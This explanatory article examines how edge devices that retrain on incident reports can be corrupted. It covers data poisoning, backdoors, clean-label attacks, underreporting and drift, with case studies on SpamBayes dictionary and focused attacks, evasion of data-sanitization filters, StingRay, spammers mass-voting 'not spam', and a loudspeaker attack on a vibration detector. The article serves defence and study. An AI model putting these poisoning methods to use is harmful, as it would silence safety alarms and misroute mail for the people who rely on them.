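# Devices that retrain themselves on incident reports: data poisoning, wrong labels and drift as safety risks

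## How a device learns from incident reports and what can go wrong

Engineers train most machine learning models on a fixed set of examples and test them before release. After that, the models only make predictions. In continual learning, a model keeps learning from new data after release. Some of this learning happens on an edge device, which is equipment that runs the model where the data are collected, such as a sensor, a phone, a bedside monitor or a computer in a site office. Such a device can learn from incident reports, which are records of harmful or unwanted events, typed by a person or generated by a sensor.

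A device that learns from the accidents at its own site should get better at warning of the next one. But incident reports are often its only information about those accidents. If the reports are false, mistaken or missing, or if the site changes, what the device learns may not match the site's actual risks, and it will base its next warnings on that. In *Machine learning principles*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre treats any case in which data from operation affect a model's behaviour as continual learning, and warns that such learning is not always obvious. These problems can therefore also affect products that aren't advertised as retraining themselves.

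### One report, from event to decision

In a hypothetical warehouse, a small computer beside the loading dock estimates each shift's risk of a forklift accident or near miss. It reads floor moisture, lighting, forklift speeds and the number of people on the dock. When the risk passes a threshold, the computer caps the forklifts' speed.

Suppose a forklift stops a metre short of a worker one night. The supervisor might type two lines about it into a tablet hours later, or never report it because they were tired and nobody was hurt. If there is an entry, software finds the sensor readings for that shift and labels them "incident". It labels every shift without an entry "no incident" by default. Much of the trouble starts with this default, because it gives unreported incidents the wrong label.

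The device now stores the labelled record. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) covers about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside wearables and industrial sensors, and describes the same few parts in all of them. An admission condition determines whether a new record enters a buffer, and a trigger condition determines when training starts. The surveyed systems that must retain old skills while adding new ones usually start training when the buffer is full. One system waits until its accuracy drops below a set level.

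Training compares the model's predictions with the labels and adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the difference. For images and sound, small devices usually train only a small classifier. A larger network, trained beforehand and then frozen, condenses the raw input for it. This limits how much of the model a bad batch of labels can alter, but bad labels can still affect the device's decisions because the classifier produces them.

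The updated model then replaces the old one and sets the speed caps for the following nights. If it slows forklifts on wet nights, fewer of them will come close to people on those nights, so the model will change next year's reports. The best-known example of such a feedback loop is police patrol software.

### Why train on the device at all

Edge models are usually trained centrally and then sent to devices, according to guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security that took effect in July 2026. Organisations run them at the edge to get quick responses, use less bandwidth and keep the service running when the connection fails.

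Training on the device can help because sites differ. Pavan and colleagues note that models trained on curated data often do worse in the field because field data rarely match the training data. A warehouse with a sloping dock and an old fleet, for example, has its own risks. Training on the device can also help protect privacy. NCSC points out that a device can update its model without the update leaving the device, so reports about named workers could stay in the building, although the Canadian Centre cautions that edge AI does not guarantee privacy. Some sites, such as a mine or a ship, may also have no connection for sending reports.

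Pavan and colleagues see no advantage in training on the device if conditions stay the same after installation, because engineers could then collect more labelled data and retrain offline more reliably.

Training on the device also limits the data and memory available. One site produces perhaps a couple of dozen incidents a year, while a central team can pool reports from hundreds of sites. *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical memory budget for the smallest class of device at 100 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. A year of 1,000 shift records, each with 50 four-byte readings, takes up 200 kilobytes before any training begins. A phone or a site computer has thousands of times more memory, so a shortage of correct labels is a much bigger problem there than a shortage of memory.

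The lack of an expert to check the model is probably the most important loss for safety. A central team can test a model before it ships, but a device that retrains itself produces a new model after that testing is done. Pavan and colleagues list the inability to validate the final system before it starts work among the field's defining constraints. Researchers work around this by replaying recorded data to a simulated device, which tests the learning method but not the eventual model. The Canadian Centre adds that working offline can delay both software fixes and oversight. NCSC notes that local learning affects only one instance of the model. Each device therefore drifts differently, and a hundred warehouses would end up with a hundred slightly different models.

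Pavan and colleagues list only six works in which a device with a named application keeps adapting through repeated change. Two calibrate sensors, two read brain signals and two recognise physical activities. None learns from accident reports filed by staff, so much of the evidence on what can go wrong comes from related systems, many of which run on ordinary servers.

### False entries, honest mistakes and missing reports

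Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering training data in order to change what a model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts such attacks by what the attacker wants:

- Availability poisoning does general damage, until the model is of no use to anyone. Example: a disgruntled employee files so many invented near misses that the device caps speeds on every shift, and the site switches it off.
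- Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen cases. Example: one crew files false reports against a rival crew's shifts, so that the device slows only the rivals.
- Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden trigger. Example: an attacker adds dangerous shifts with the label "no incident" and a particular sticker in the camera's view, and the device later stays silent whenever the sticker appears.

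The simplest attack is label flipping, in which an attacker who can set labels submits examples with the wrong ones. A few such examples may be enough to change the device's output for a chosen case. General damage may take a large share of the data, and it tends to be noticed because ordinary measures of accuracy fall. According to NIST, targeted attacks are much harder to defend against. A backdoor has no effect on a test set that lacks its trigger. Not letting people set labels gives only partial protection, because in a clean-label attack the attacker controls the examples while some other process labels them. Someone who can tamper with a sensor therefore does not need access to the reporting form.

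Label noise means wrong labels that nobody intended as an attack, such as when a supervisor picks Tuesday's shift from the menu for a near miss that happened on Wednesday. Labels are incomplete when nobody reports an event, so the training data record it as a non-event. For example, a driver who brakes in time may not report the near miss. A label can also be correct when the device requests it but outdated, or even wrong, by the time it arrives, as Lourenço and colleagues point out.

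A false entry gives the training algorithm the same data whether it was deliberate or a mistake. Intent still matters when designing a defence, because mistakes tend to be scattered across the records, while an attacker can place every false entry where it does the most harm. Missing reports also follow a pattern, and the best figures on this come from hospitals.

### How many incidents go unreported

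The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* in 2025. Its investigators had identified harm among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, and then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded it. These systems are hospital databases, not edge devices, but a bedside monitor would learn from this kind of record.

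Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* covers patients who left hospital in October 2018. In 2023, the hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events involving these patients. Their surveillance systems had captured 94 of the events (about 35%) and missed 49%. The investigators could not tell whether the remaining 16% had been captured.

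The missing half included severe events, which hospitals were no more likely to capture than temporary ones. Hospitals more often missed harm from surgery and other procedures, and teaching hospitals missed more than others did. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. HHS OIG traces many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm, which better reporting software would do little to fix.

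The 49% and the 86% that hospitals missed according to a 2012 report measure different things, although TechTarget compares them and calls the change an improvement. The 86% comes from HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, which estimated that incident reporting systems captured 14% of harm events. The 2025 count also includes other surveillance, which found most of the 94 events. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of them and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. A device that learns only from what staff type in may therefore learn from a share of harm events closer to the old 14%.

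Even fewer reports reach the authorities. HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that rules required outside reporting for 15 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had reported five of those and voluntarily reported seven others. A model trained on the outside reports would have had 12 events to learn from.

### A site with 1,000 shifts

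Underreporting lowers the incident rate that a device learns. In an invented example, a warehouse runs 1,000 shifts a year, and 20 of them have an incident, a true rate of 2%. Staff report only 10 of these, so the device stores 10 shifts as incidents and 990 as quiet, and learns a rate of 1%.

The device then receives five false entries, each reporting an incident on a shift when nothing happened. It now stores 15 incidents, and the learned rate rises to 1.5%. The overall rate is more accurate than before, with an error of half a percentage point instead of one. But although the false entries make up only 0.5% of all records, they are a third of the recorded incidents, which the device uses to learn to recognise danger.

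For example, the year might have 500 night shifts and 500 day shifts, with 16 of the 20 true incidents happening at night.

| What the records hold | Night incidents | Day incidents | Rate for the site | Night risk relative to day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true incidents | 16 (3.2%) | 4 (0.8%) | 2.0% | 4 times |
| Half of them, missing evenly | 8 (1.6%) | 2 (0.4%) | 1.0% | 4 times |
| The same, plus five false day reports | 8 (1.6%) | 7 (1.4%) | 1.5% | 1.1 times |
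| Half of them, missing mostly at night | 6 (1.2%) | 4 (0.8%) | 1.0% | 1.5 times |

If half the reports are missing from both day and night shifts, the recorded incident rates are halved, but nights still look four times as dangerous as days. That can be harmless if the device only ranks shifts by risk, but not if it acts at a fixed threshold. For example, if the device caps forklift speed when the risk is above 2%, it would slow the forklifts every night with complete records, but never with half the reports missing.

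The five false day reports nearly erase the difference between night and day, although they bring the overall rate closer to the truth. Uneven underreporting does similar damage even when every report is true. If the night crew reports 6 of their 16 incidents and the day crew reports all 4 of theirs, nights look only one and a half times as dangerous as days. Such unevenness seems common, since the reporting gaps in the hospital figures varied with the type of care and the type of hospital.

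When engineers adjust training to account for rare incidents, they often also increase the influence of false entries. If 15 of 1,000 records are incidents, a model that never predicts one is right 98.5% of the time, so engineers often give incidents and quiet shifts equal total weight. Each recorded incident then counts as much as about 66 quiet shifts, and the five false entries among the 15 carry a sixth of the total training weight, although they make up only 0.5% of the records.

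The arithmetic fits in one line. If *r* is the true incident rate, *c* the chance that staff report a true incident, and *f* the chance that a quiet shift gets a false report, then the recorded rate is

*q* = *rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*.

Here that gives 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × (5/980) = 0.015. The device observes only *q*, and infinitely many combinations of the other three quantities produce the same value. Collecting the same kind of data over more shifts will not show which combination is correct. Someone has to use a source other than these records to find out how much goes unreported, as the inspector general did for the hospitals.

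### When the site itself changes

So far the warehouse has stood still. Distribution drift is a change over time in the data that a device meets. Pavan and colleagues describe each record as a pair, the readings *x* and the label *y*, drawn from a probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) that may shift after installation. It can shift in three ways:

- The inputs change, *p*(*x*). Example: new lamps make every night reading look like a day reading.
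- The frequency of incidents changes, *p*(*y*). Example: the weeks before Christmas bring twice as many near misses.
- The relation between the two changes, *p*(*y*|*x*), the chance of an incident given the readings. Example: the brakes wear, and a speed that was safe last year no longer is.

More than one of these changes can happen at once. A device can detect new inputs from its own readings, although Lourenço and colleagues report that detectors that monitor only the inputs raise many false alarms. A change in the relation between readings and outcomes, such as the one caused by worn brakes, is harder to detect. If nothing in the readings reflects it, no method can detect it from unlabelled data. Only incident reports, half of which are missing, would reveal it.

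Reporting habits also drift. Suppose true incidents at the warehouse double from 20 to 40 a year, while a new bonus for accident-free months cuts the share that staff report from a half to a quarter. Staff still file 10 true reports a year, so the reported rate stays the same even though the actual rate has doubled.

According to CPO Magazine, the government guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) associates drift with a gradual loss of accuracy and poisoning with sharp spikes. This rule of thumb may help detect a clumsy attack, but five false entries spread over a year make no spike. Drift can also be sudden, as when new lamps ruin a model's accuracy overnight.

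### Forgetting and the usual safeguards

A device can get worse even when its incident reports are perfect. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains only on new data. For example, training on a summer of dry shifts can overwrite the weights that encoded the danger of an icy ramp. *Hypnos* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a device that learns entirely on its own hardware stays available while it adapts, but forgets more. It proposes a charger with extra memory and computing power, so that the heavier training takes place while the device charges.

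The standard remedy is a replay buffer, a stored sample of old data that the device mixes into each new round of training. Usually, once the buffer is full, each new record overwrites one picked at random, so the buffer roughly mirrors the data as a whole and holds few incidents when they are rare. A buffer of 200 records from the warehouse would hold about three incidents, one of them false. Reserving space for incidents would keep all 15, but also replay the five false ones in every later round.

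A validation gate is a test that an updated model must pass before it replaces the one in use. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) built one for a US Navy vision system. New weights had to meet safety and performance standards, and by default a human supervisor had to approve them. NCSC would treat any retrained model as a new model, which may need tests as rigorous as those before the first release. The gate's reliability depends on its trusted test set, the checked examples kept out of training. If the warehouse takes its test set from its own reports, shifts with unreported incidents will be labelled incident-free, and a model that correctly flags those incidents will score lower. Twenty true incidents a year are also very few to test on.

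Rollback returns a device to an earlier saved version of its model and related data. It has to restore the data too, because false entries left in the buffer will bring the fault back in the next round of training. Rollback also requires someone to know which version was the last good one.

In human review, a person checks entries before training or a candidate model before release. NCSC suggests automatically requesting human verification whenever some measure of the model moves too far from its earlier value. The warehouse has only 15 entries a year, so checking them takes little time, and a supervisor who compares them with the camera footage has a fair chance of catching the five false ones. The ten unreported incidents, however, are scattered among 985 shifts marked quiet, so a reviewer who picks quiet shifts at random will have to check about a hundred to find one.

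## A spam filter retrained on mail that attackers send

In the warehouse example, a supervisor could catch the five false entries because their labels were wrong, but data poisoning can also work when every label is correct. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

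In the study's main scenario, SpamBayes filters mail for a whole organisation, so it is not an edge device. It can also run as one person's filter, and Nelson and colleagues expect the attacks to work about as well there. Like the warehouse computer, it is vulnerable in both cases because it keeps retraining on records that other people create.

The filter sorts mail into spam, "ham" (legitimate mail) and "unsure". The organisation retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff have received. Anyone who knows a staff member's address can therefore add to the training data by sending an email. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and that the organisation always labels the attacker's mail as spam.

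The attacker wants the filter to block good mail. A spammer might do this to make the filter so unreliable that people switch it off. A dishonest contractor might do it to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid.

### How the score of one word changes

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score from 0 (typical of ham) to 1 (typical of spam). The raw score of a word *w* is

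*P*(*w*) = *N*<sub>H</sub>·*N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) / (*N*<sub>H</sub>·*N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) + *N*<sub>S</sub>·*N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*)).

*N*<sub>S</sub> and *N*<sub>H</sub> are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) and *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) are the numbers of those messages that contain the word *w*. The formula compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of ham that does. If both shares are 2%, the score is 0.5.

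A raw score from two or three messages isn't worth much, so SpamBayes smooths it:

*f*(*w*) = *s*/(*s* + *N*(*w*)) · *x* + *N*(*w*)/(*s* + *N*(*w*)) · *P*(*w*).

Here *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is the score given to a word that appears in no training message, and *s* sets how much weight *x* gets. A rare word's score stays near *x*, while a common word's score is close to its raw score.

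Suppose the training data hold 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the word "agenda" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 40 of the ham messages. Its raw score is

5,000 × 2 / (5,000 × 2 + 5,000 × 40) = 0.048.

With *s* = 1 and *x* = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, smoothing raises this to 0.06. An attacker now sends 101 messages that contain "agenda", and the organisation trains on them as spam. There are now 5,101 spam messages, 103 of them with the word, and the raw score becomes

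5,000 × 103 / (5,000 × 103 + 5,101 × 40) = 0.716.

The smoothed score is 0.71. A word that staff use to arrange meetings has become evidence of spam, although their own mail has not changed. The same 101 messages affect other words very differently, as these invented counts show:

| Word | Ham with the word | Spam with the word before the attack | Smoothed score before | Smoothed score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
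| A very common word | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| "Agenda" | 40 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| A supplier's name | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

The 101 attack messages barely change a common word's score, because they are few next to 2,000, but they change a rare word's score a lot, because few other messages contain it. Five false entries mattered so much in the warehouse for the same reason, since it had only 15 recorded incidents.

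To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with the scores furthest from 0.5 and combines them with a method by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

*I* = (1 + *H* − *S*)/2, where *H* = 1 − χ²<sub>2*n*</sub>(−2 Σ ln *f*(*w*)).

*S* has the same form as *H*, with 1 − *f*(*w*) in place of *f*(*w*). Here χ²<sub>2*n*</sub> is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, and *n* is the number of tokens. By default, the filter labels a message ham if *I* is at most 0.15, spam if *I* is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise. If a message has 20 such tokens that all behave like "agenda", the attack raises *I* from almost 0 to about 0.94, and the message goes to the spam folder.

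### Why the attack needs no false label

The attack mail is unsolicited, and a person who checked the labels would confirm that every message is spam. It damages the filter because the label describes the message as a whole, but the training algorithm counts it against each word, including words that are common in legitimate mail.

NIST calls this a clean-label attack. The warehouse device has the same weakness. Someone could make it treat bright light as a sign of danger by staging real near misses, always on brightly lit day shifts, even though each incident report would be accurate.

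Nelson and colleagues treat the attacker as limited because the attacker's emails enter the training data labelled only as spam. An attacker who could also get emails labelled as legitimate into the training data might be able to get spam into people's inboxes.

### The dictionary attack

The simplest attack is to send emails that contain a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tried this on training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the emails of the energy company Enron. They compared three word lists:

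- the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary
- the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups
- every possible token, which no real attacker could send but which shows the worst case.

With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham. The Aspell list did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings found in real mail. The worst-case list quickly made the filter label all ham as spam. Nelson and colleagues judge that most users would gain nothing from the filter by the 1% mark, which seems fair, since they would have to search the spam folder for about a third of their legitimate mail.

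The 1% figure counts messages, and Nelson and colleagues themselves caution that the attack messages are very long. With 204 attack messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell attack contained 7 times as many. Even with 101 messages, the ratio would be above three, so most of the training text would come from the attacker.

That makes the attack easier to stop than the headline suggests. In a message to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from any one email. An attacker could then split the dictionary across several emails. But at 900 words per message, the Usenet list would fill 100 messages, and getting each word into 101 spam messages would take about 10,000 emails.

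Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that resets the filter's two thresholds after each retraining. They reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam together, so spam might still score higher than ham. The defence kept ham out of the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack mail was only 1% of the inbox, so it would save users little time.

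### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words. The dishonest contractor can guess much of a rival's bid, such as the names of the company, its products and its staff. If the customer uses a standard form for bids, the rest is easy to guess too. The contractor sends the customer spam containing those words, and the filter learns to block the bid before it arrives.

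Nelson and colleagues tested this on inboxes of 5,000 messages, with 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. They sent 300 attack messages, which is 6% of 5,000, although they report 16%. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's tokens, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the tokens guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

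Partial guesses work because words in the attack mail rise sharply in score, while the target's other words fall only slightly. In the example above, the score for "agenda" would drop from 0.048 to 0.047 before smoothing if the attacker left the word out.

As with other targeted attacks, the damage is hard to notice. A customer who never receives a particular bid may assume that nobody sent it.

### Testing each message before training on it

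The defence that Nelson and colleagues call Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, looks at what a message does to the filter instead of what it looks like. For each candidate message, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets wrong.
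4. Repeat this with five random draws, average the difference, and reject the candidate if it makes the results much worse.

The training set is deliberately tiny so that one bad message among 21 has a visible effect. The same message might have no measurable effect among 10,000.

In a preliminary experiment, Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. It caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages correctly recognised by at least 6.8 on average, against at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A simple cut-off between these numbers separated the two kinds of message, though the experiment was small and the gap is not huge.

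RONI could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam. It measures harm on mail that the organisation already has, but the attack targets mail that has not yet arrived. If none of the 50 test messages mentions the rival company, raising the spam score of the company's name does not change how the filter classifies any of them. A larger test set helps only if it happens to contain messages similar to the target.

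The same test would work even less well in the warehouse. With 15 recorded incidents among 1,000 shifts, a random draw of 50 shifts contains less than one incident on average, so the test could barely measure whether a new entry makes the device worse at recognising danger. The test could also reject an honest report. The first report of a new hazard may well contradict older records, in which similar shifts passed without incident, yet it is the report the device most needs to learn from.

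RONI also takes a lot of computation, because it trains several models for every candidate. Training them is easy for a word-counting filter with 20 messages, but much harder for a neural network on a small device.

### Attacks built to pass data filters

A more common kind of data filter discards the examples that look least like the rest, without testing the effect of each one. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built attacks to get past five such filters. Some measured how far an example lay from the average of its class or from its nearest neighbours, and one discarded examples that a trained model fitted badly. In each test, the defender removed the most unusual 5% of each class before training.

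Adding 3% poisoned data, or about 124 messages to 4,137, raised a spam classifier's error on Enron mail from 3% to 24%. On film reviews, the error of a classifier that separates praise from criticism rose from 12% to 29%.

The attacks used two tricks. The first was to put the poisoned examples close together. A filter that measures distance to neighbours can catch a single strange example, but near-copies look normal by that measure because each has others close by. The second was to treat the filter's limits as constraints in an optimisation problem and search for the most harmful examples that met them. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for two common types of linear classifier and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, an attacker needs only two distinct examples, one per class, repeated as often as necessary. Bunching the examples together therefore does little or nothing to weaken the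 attack.

These attackers had big advantages. They knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and they controlled both the contents and the labels of what they added. The emails they added were lists of word counts, which a human reader might have recognised as nonsense. Results varied between datasets, and the only attack tried on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 did little damage.

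Attackers who could only attach wrong labels to existing examples were much less successful against the same filters. This suggests that, in the warehouse, someone with access to both the sensors and the reporting tablet is considerably more dangerous than someone with only the tablet.

Koh and colleagues did not test RONI, which, unlike their five filters, needs a set of trusted examples. They call it an open question whether a defense with only a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting good data. A defender with a large trusted set could avoid poisoning by training on that set alone.

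In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tested RONI against an attack called StingRay. StingRay starts with genuine examples that resemble the target but already have the label the attacker wants for it. It then copies a few of the target's features into each example and drops any altered example that would noticeably harm the model by itself. Because the harm comes from many small changes in the same direction, a test that examines entries one at a time is poorly suited to detecting it.

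One of the systems Suciu and colleagues attacked was a detector of malicious Android apps. To make it pass one malicious app as harmless, the attacker added some of that app's features to harmless apps. About half of the attempts succeeded, with 77 poisoned apps on average, and the detector's overall performance barely changed. To check whether altered apps would still be labelled harmless, Suciu and colleagues submitted them to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs. Of the 11,847 apps whose originals still counted as harmless, 89% kept that label after the changes.

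Suciu and colleagues found that RONI undid none of the successful attacks they examined on this detector or on a second system, which predicts from tweets and public databases which software flaws attackers will exploit. The test put RONI at a slight disadvantage, because they used a version without a clean test set and could check only the cases where it finished in time. They then tried a version that measures each entry's effect on the one case the model got wrong. It fixed 15% of the attacks on the malware detector and 40% of those on the exploit predictor, but it also cut the predictor's overall performance by about a third. This version works only once someone knows which case the model got wrong, and for a safety device that could be after an accident.

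StingRay at first succeeded in only 6% of its attempts against the exploit predictor. The attacker could post tweets but could not edit the vulnerability databases that supplied other inputs. Inputs from independent sources may therefore protect a model better than a filter on the finished records. In the warehouse, a forger with access to the reporting tablet and one camera would still have to make the false report agree with the floor sensor data and the forklifts' speed logs.

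### False reports in real use

All these attacks took place in experiments. At the time, people disputed whether spammers poisoned filters with extra words. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) examined claims by the mail-security companies Postini and Cloudmark that random legitimate words could spoil a statistical filter. Two years later, Mason wrote that the attack in the SpamBayes study closely resembled one in a 2004 report, and that to his knowledge spammers had not used it in the four years since.

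There is better evidence for a more direct method, deliberately mislabeling mail. Large webmail services learn from their users' clicks. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes how Google used clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", together with automatic verdicts, to give each sender a reputation. Mail from senders with very low reputations went straight to spam.

As in the warehouse, many reports were missing because many users rarely or never clicked either button. If fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training data as good mail. To reduce this problem, Google used several rules of thumb to choose training messages.

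Spammers then began to submit their own reports. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. This kept their sending addresses in good standing for longer. A detection method that grouped accounts by behaviour found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

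Gmail faced the same tactic. Bursztein (2018) describes his work on Google's defences against abuse in *Attacks against machine learning*, an article on his own website. He reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam", and he counts at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. He calls them attempts and gives no figures for their effect, so his account is good evidence that attackers try to poison a filter through user reports, but not that they succeed.

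People can also use reports to attack something legitimate. Bursztein describes users of the message board 4chan leaving thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in app stores. He advises checking whether a report is genuine and combining it with other signals before it triggers any penalty.

For retraining, he recommends a validation gate, a comparison of each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and a cap on how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. A cap is practical at Gmail, with more than 900 million users according to *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail* by Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti. In a warehouse where two supervisors file nearly all the reports, a cap tight enough to stop a dishonest supervisor would also discard many of the honest one's reports.

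## A factory vibration sensor that learns a fault as normal

A small vibration sensor on the casing of a factory machine can report incidents without anyone's involvement. It raises an alarm when the vibration pattern changes. Some of these sensors learn on site what normal vibration looks like. An attacker who can influence this learning can suppress the alarm for a chosen fault, so the sensor never reports it.

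In *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) used a loudspeaker to make a healthy fan look faulty while the detector was learning. The detector later accepted the real fault as normal. Unlike SpamBayes, the detector is software for edge devices, and it can run on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a cheap microcontroller board with 264 kilobytes of memory.

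Sunaga, Kondo and Matsutani developed the design, and their paper *Addressing Gap between Training Data and Deployed Environment by On-Device Learning* (2022) explains why it trains in place. They recorded the same kind of fan in a quiet office and next to a noisy ventilation fan. Models trained on the office recordings failed to recognise a healthy fan at full speed in the noisy spot, but a model trained in that spot recognised it. Training in place also saves battery, because the sensor transmits a 20-byte result instead of a kilobyte or more of measurements for retraining elsewhere.

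### Learning only from normal vibration

Factories have many recordings of machines running well and few of machines breaking, so the detector trains only on normal vibration. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them.

In the attacked system, an accelerometer measures movement 100 times a second. Software converts each stretch of 800 measurements, or eight seconds, into a frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly the fan shakes at each frequency. The autoencoder compresses the spectrum into 10 numbers and rebuilds it from them. Because it has so few numbers to work from, it can rebuild only patterns similar to those it has trained on.

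The detector then measures the difference between the original spectrum and the rebuilt one. It classifies the vibration as normal if this error is below a threshold and as abnormal otherwise. The threshold is usually a little above the errors that normal vibration produces.

Nobody labels the readings, so the sensor treats whatever it records during training as normal, much as the warehouse computer treats every shift without a report as quiet.

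### An update that needs no old data

Ordinary training passes over stored data many times, which takes more memory and computing power than a small sensor has. This detector trains only the second half of the network. For a spectrum *x*, the 10 middle numbers are

*h* = *G*(*x*α + *b*),

where α and *b* are random numbers that never change after the start, and *G* squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The rebuilt spectrum is *h*β, and only the weights β change. For each new reading, the device computes

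*P*′ = *P* − *Ph*<sup>T</sup>*hP* / (1 + *hPh*<sup>T</sup>)

β′ = β + *P*′*h*<sup>T</sup>(*x* − *h*β).

The term *x* − *h*β is the error on the new reading. *P* is a 10-by-10 table that determines how much this error changes the weights. Its values shrink as readings accumulate, so the thousandth reading usually changes the model far less than the tenth. The final β is the same as if the device had stored all the readings and found the best weights for them together.

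The device can therefore delete each reading after using it, but nobody can later find a bad reading and remove it. To undo the damage, someone needs a copy of β and *P* saved before the bad reading arrived.

### A new model whenever the readings drift

A fan with three speeds has three normal patterns, which may be too many for such a small network. The detector therefore holds several models. Each model reconstructs the incoming spectrum, and the detector uses only the smallest reconstruction error. Sunaga and colleagues fitted four models into 176 kilobytes. Giving each pattern its own model reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new speed overwrites an old one.

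The detector adds a model when a drift test fires. Yamada and Matsutani (2022), in *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning*, designed the test to work with very little memory. It compares the average of the training readings with the average of the readings since then. When a reading *x* arrives, the average *c* of the previous *N* readings becomes

*c*′ = (*Nc* + *x*) / (*N* + 1),

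so the device has to store only the average and the count. In their measurements, the method used 69 kilobytes. Two established tests that store batches of readings used 619 and 1,933 kilobytes, far more than a Pico has.

Ino and colleagues scaled the distance between the two averages to be about 1 just after training, and set the drift threshold at 2. When the distance exceeds 2, the detector starts a new model and trains it on the current readings as another kind of normal.

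In this set-up, the detector learns only during a training period that the user starts after installing the sensor. The user runs the machine in its usual modes for a while, then switches the detector to monitoring, which does not change the models.

The detector counts a vibration as normal if at least one model can rebuild it well. If the error threshold stays the same, adding a model can widen the range of vibrations the detector accepts but cannot narrow it.

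### Two fans and a loudspeaker

Ino and colleagues glued two identical cooling fans together, one above the other, and attached an ADXL345, a small accelerometer chip. They unbalanced the upper fan by fixing a weight to one of its blades. Running only the lower fan produced healthy vibration, and running only the upper fan produced the fault, which showed up as an extra peak in the spectrum. A single chip measured both fans because even chips of the same model differ.

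Sound at certain pitches can shake the moving parts inside such a chip, so that it registers movement the machine did not make. The researchers adjusted the pitch and loudness of a steady tone to control the position and height of a false peak, which they matched to the peak from the unbalanced fan.

Without the attack, the detector trained one model on the healthy fan and later correctly flagged the faulty one. With the attack, events went as follows:

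1. The healthy fan ran, and the detector trained its first model.
2. The loudspeaker came on. The same healthy fan was still running, but its readings now resembled those of the faulty fan.
3. The distance between the averages rose above 2, and the detector started a second model and trained it on the false readings.
4. The loudspeaker went off and the training period ended.
5. When the healthy fan ran again, the first model rebuilt its vibration well, and the detector classified it as normal.
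6. When the faulty fan ran, the second model rebuilt its vibration well, and the detector classified that as normal too.

This is a clean-label attack. The detector was trained on the assumption that the fan was healthy, and a technician who inspected the fan during training would have found that it was. Testing the finished detector on a healthy fan would not have revealed the problem either, because the first model still worked. Only a test with that fault would have revealed it, and factories have few recordings of faults.

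The drift test made the attack easier, but removing the test would not be enough to prevent poisoning. In *A Feasibility Study of Data Poisoning against On-device Learning Edge AI* (2024), the same team had already poisoned a detector that had a single model and no drift test.

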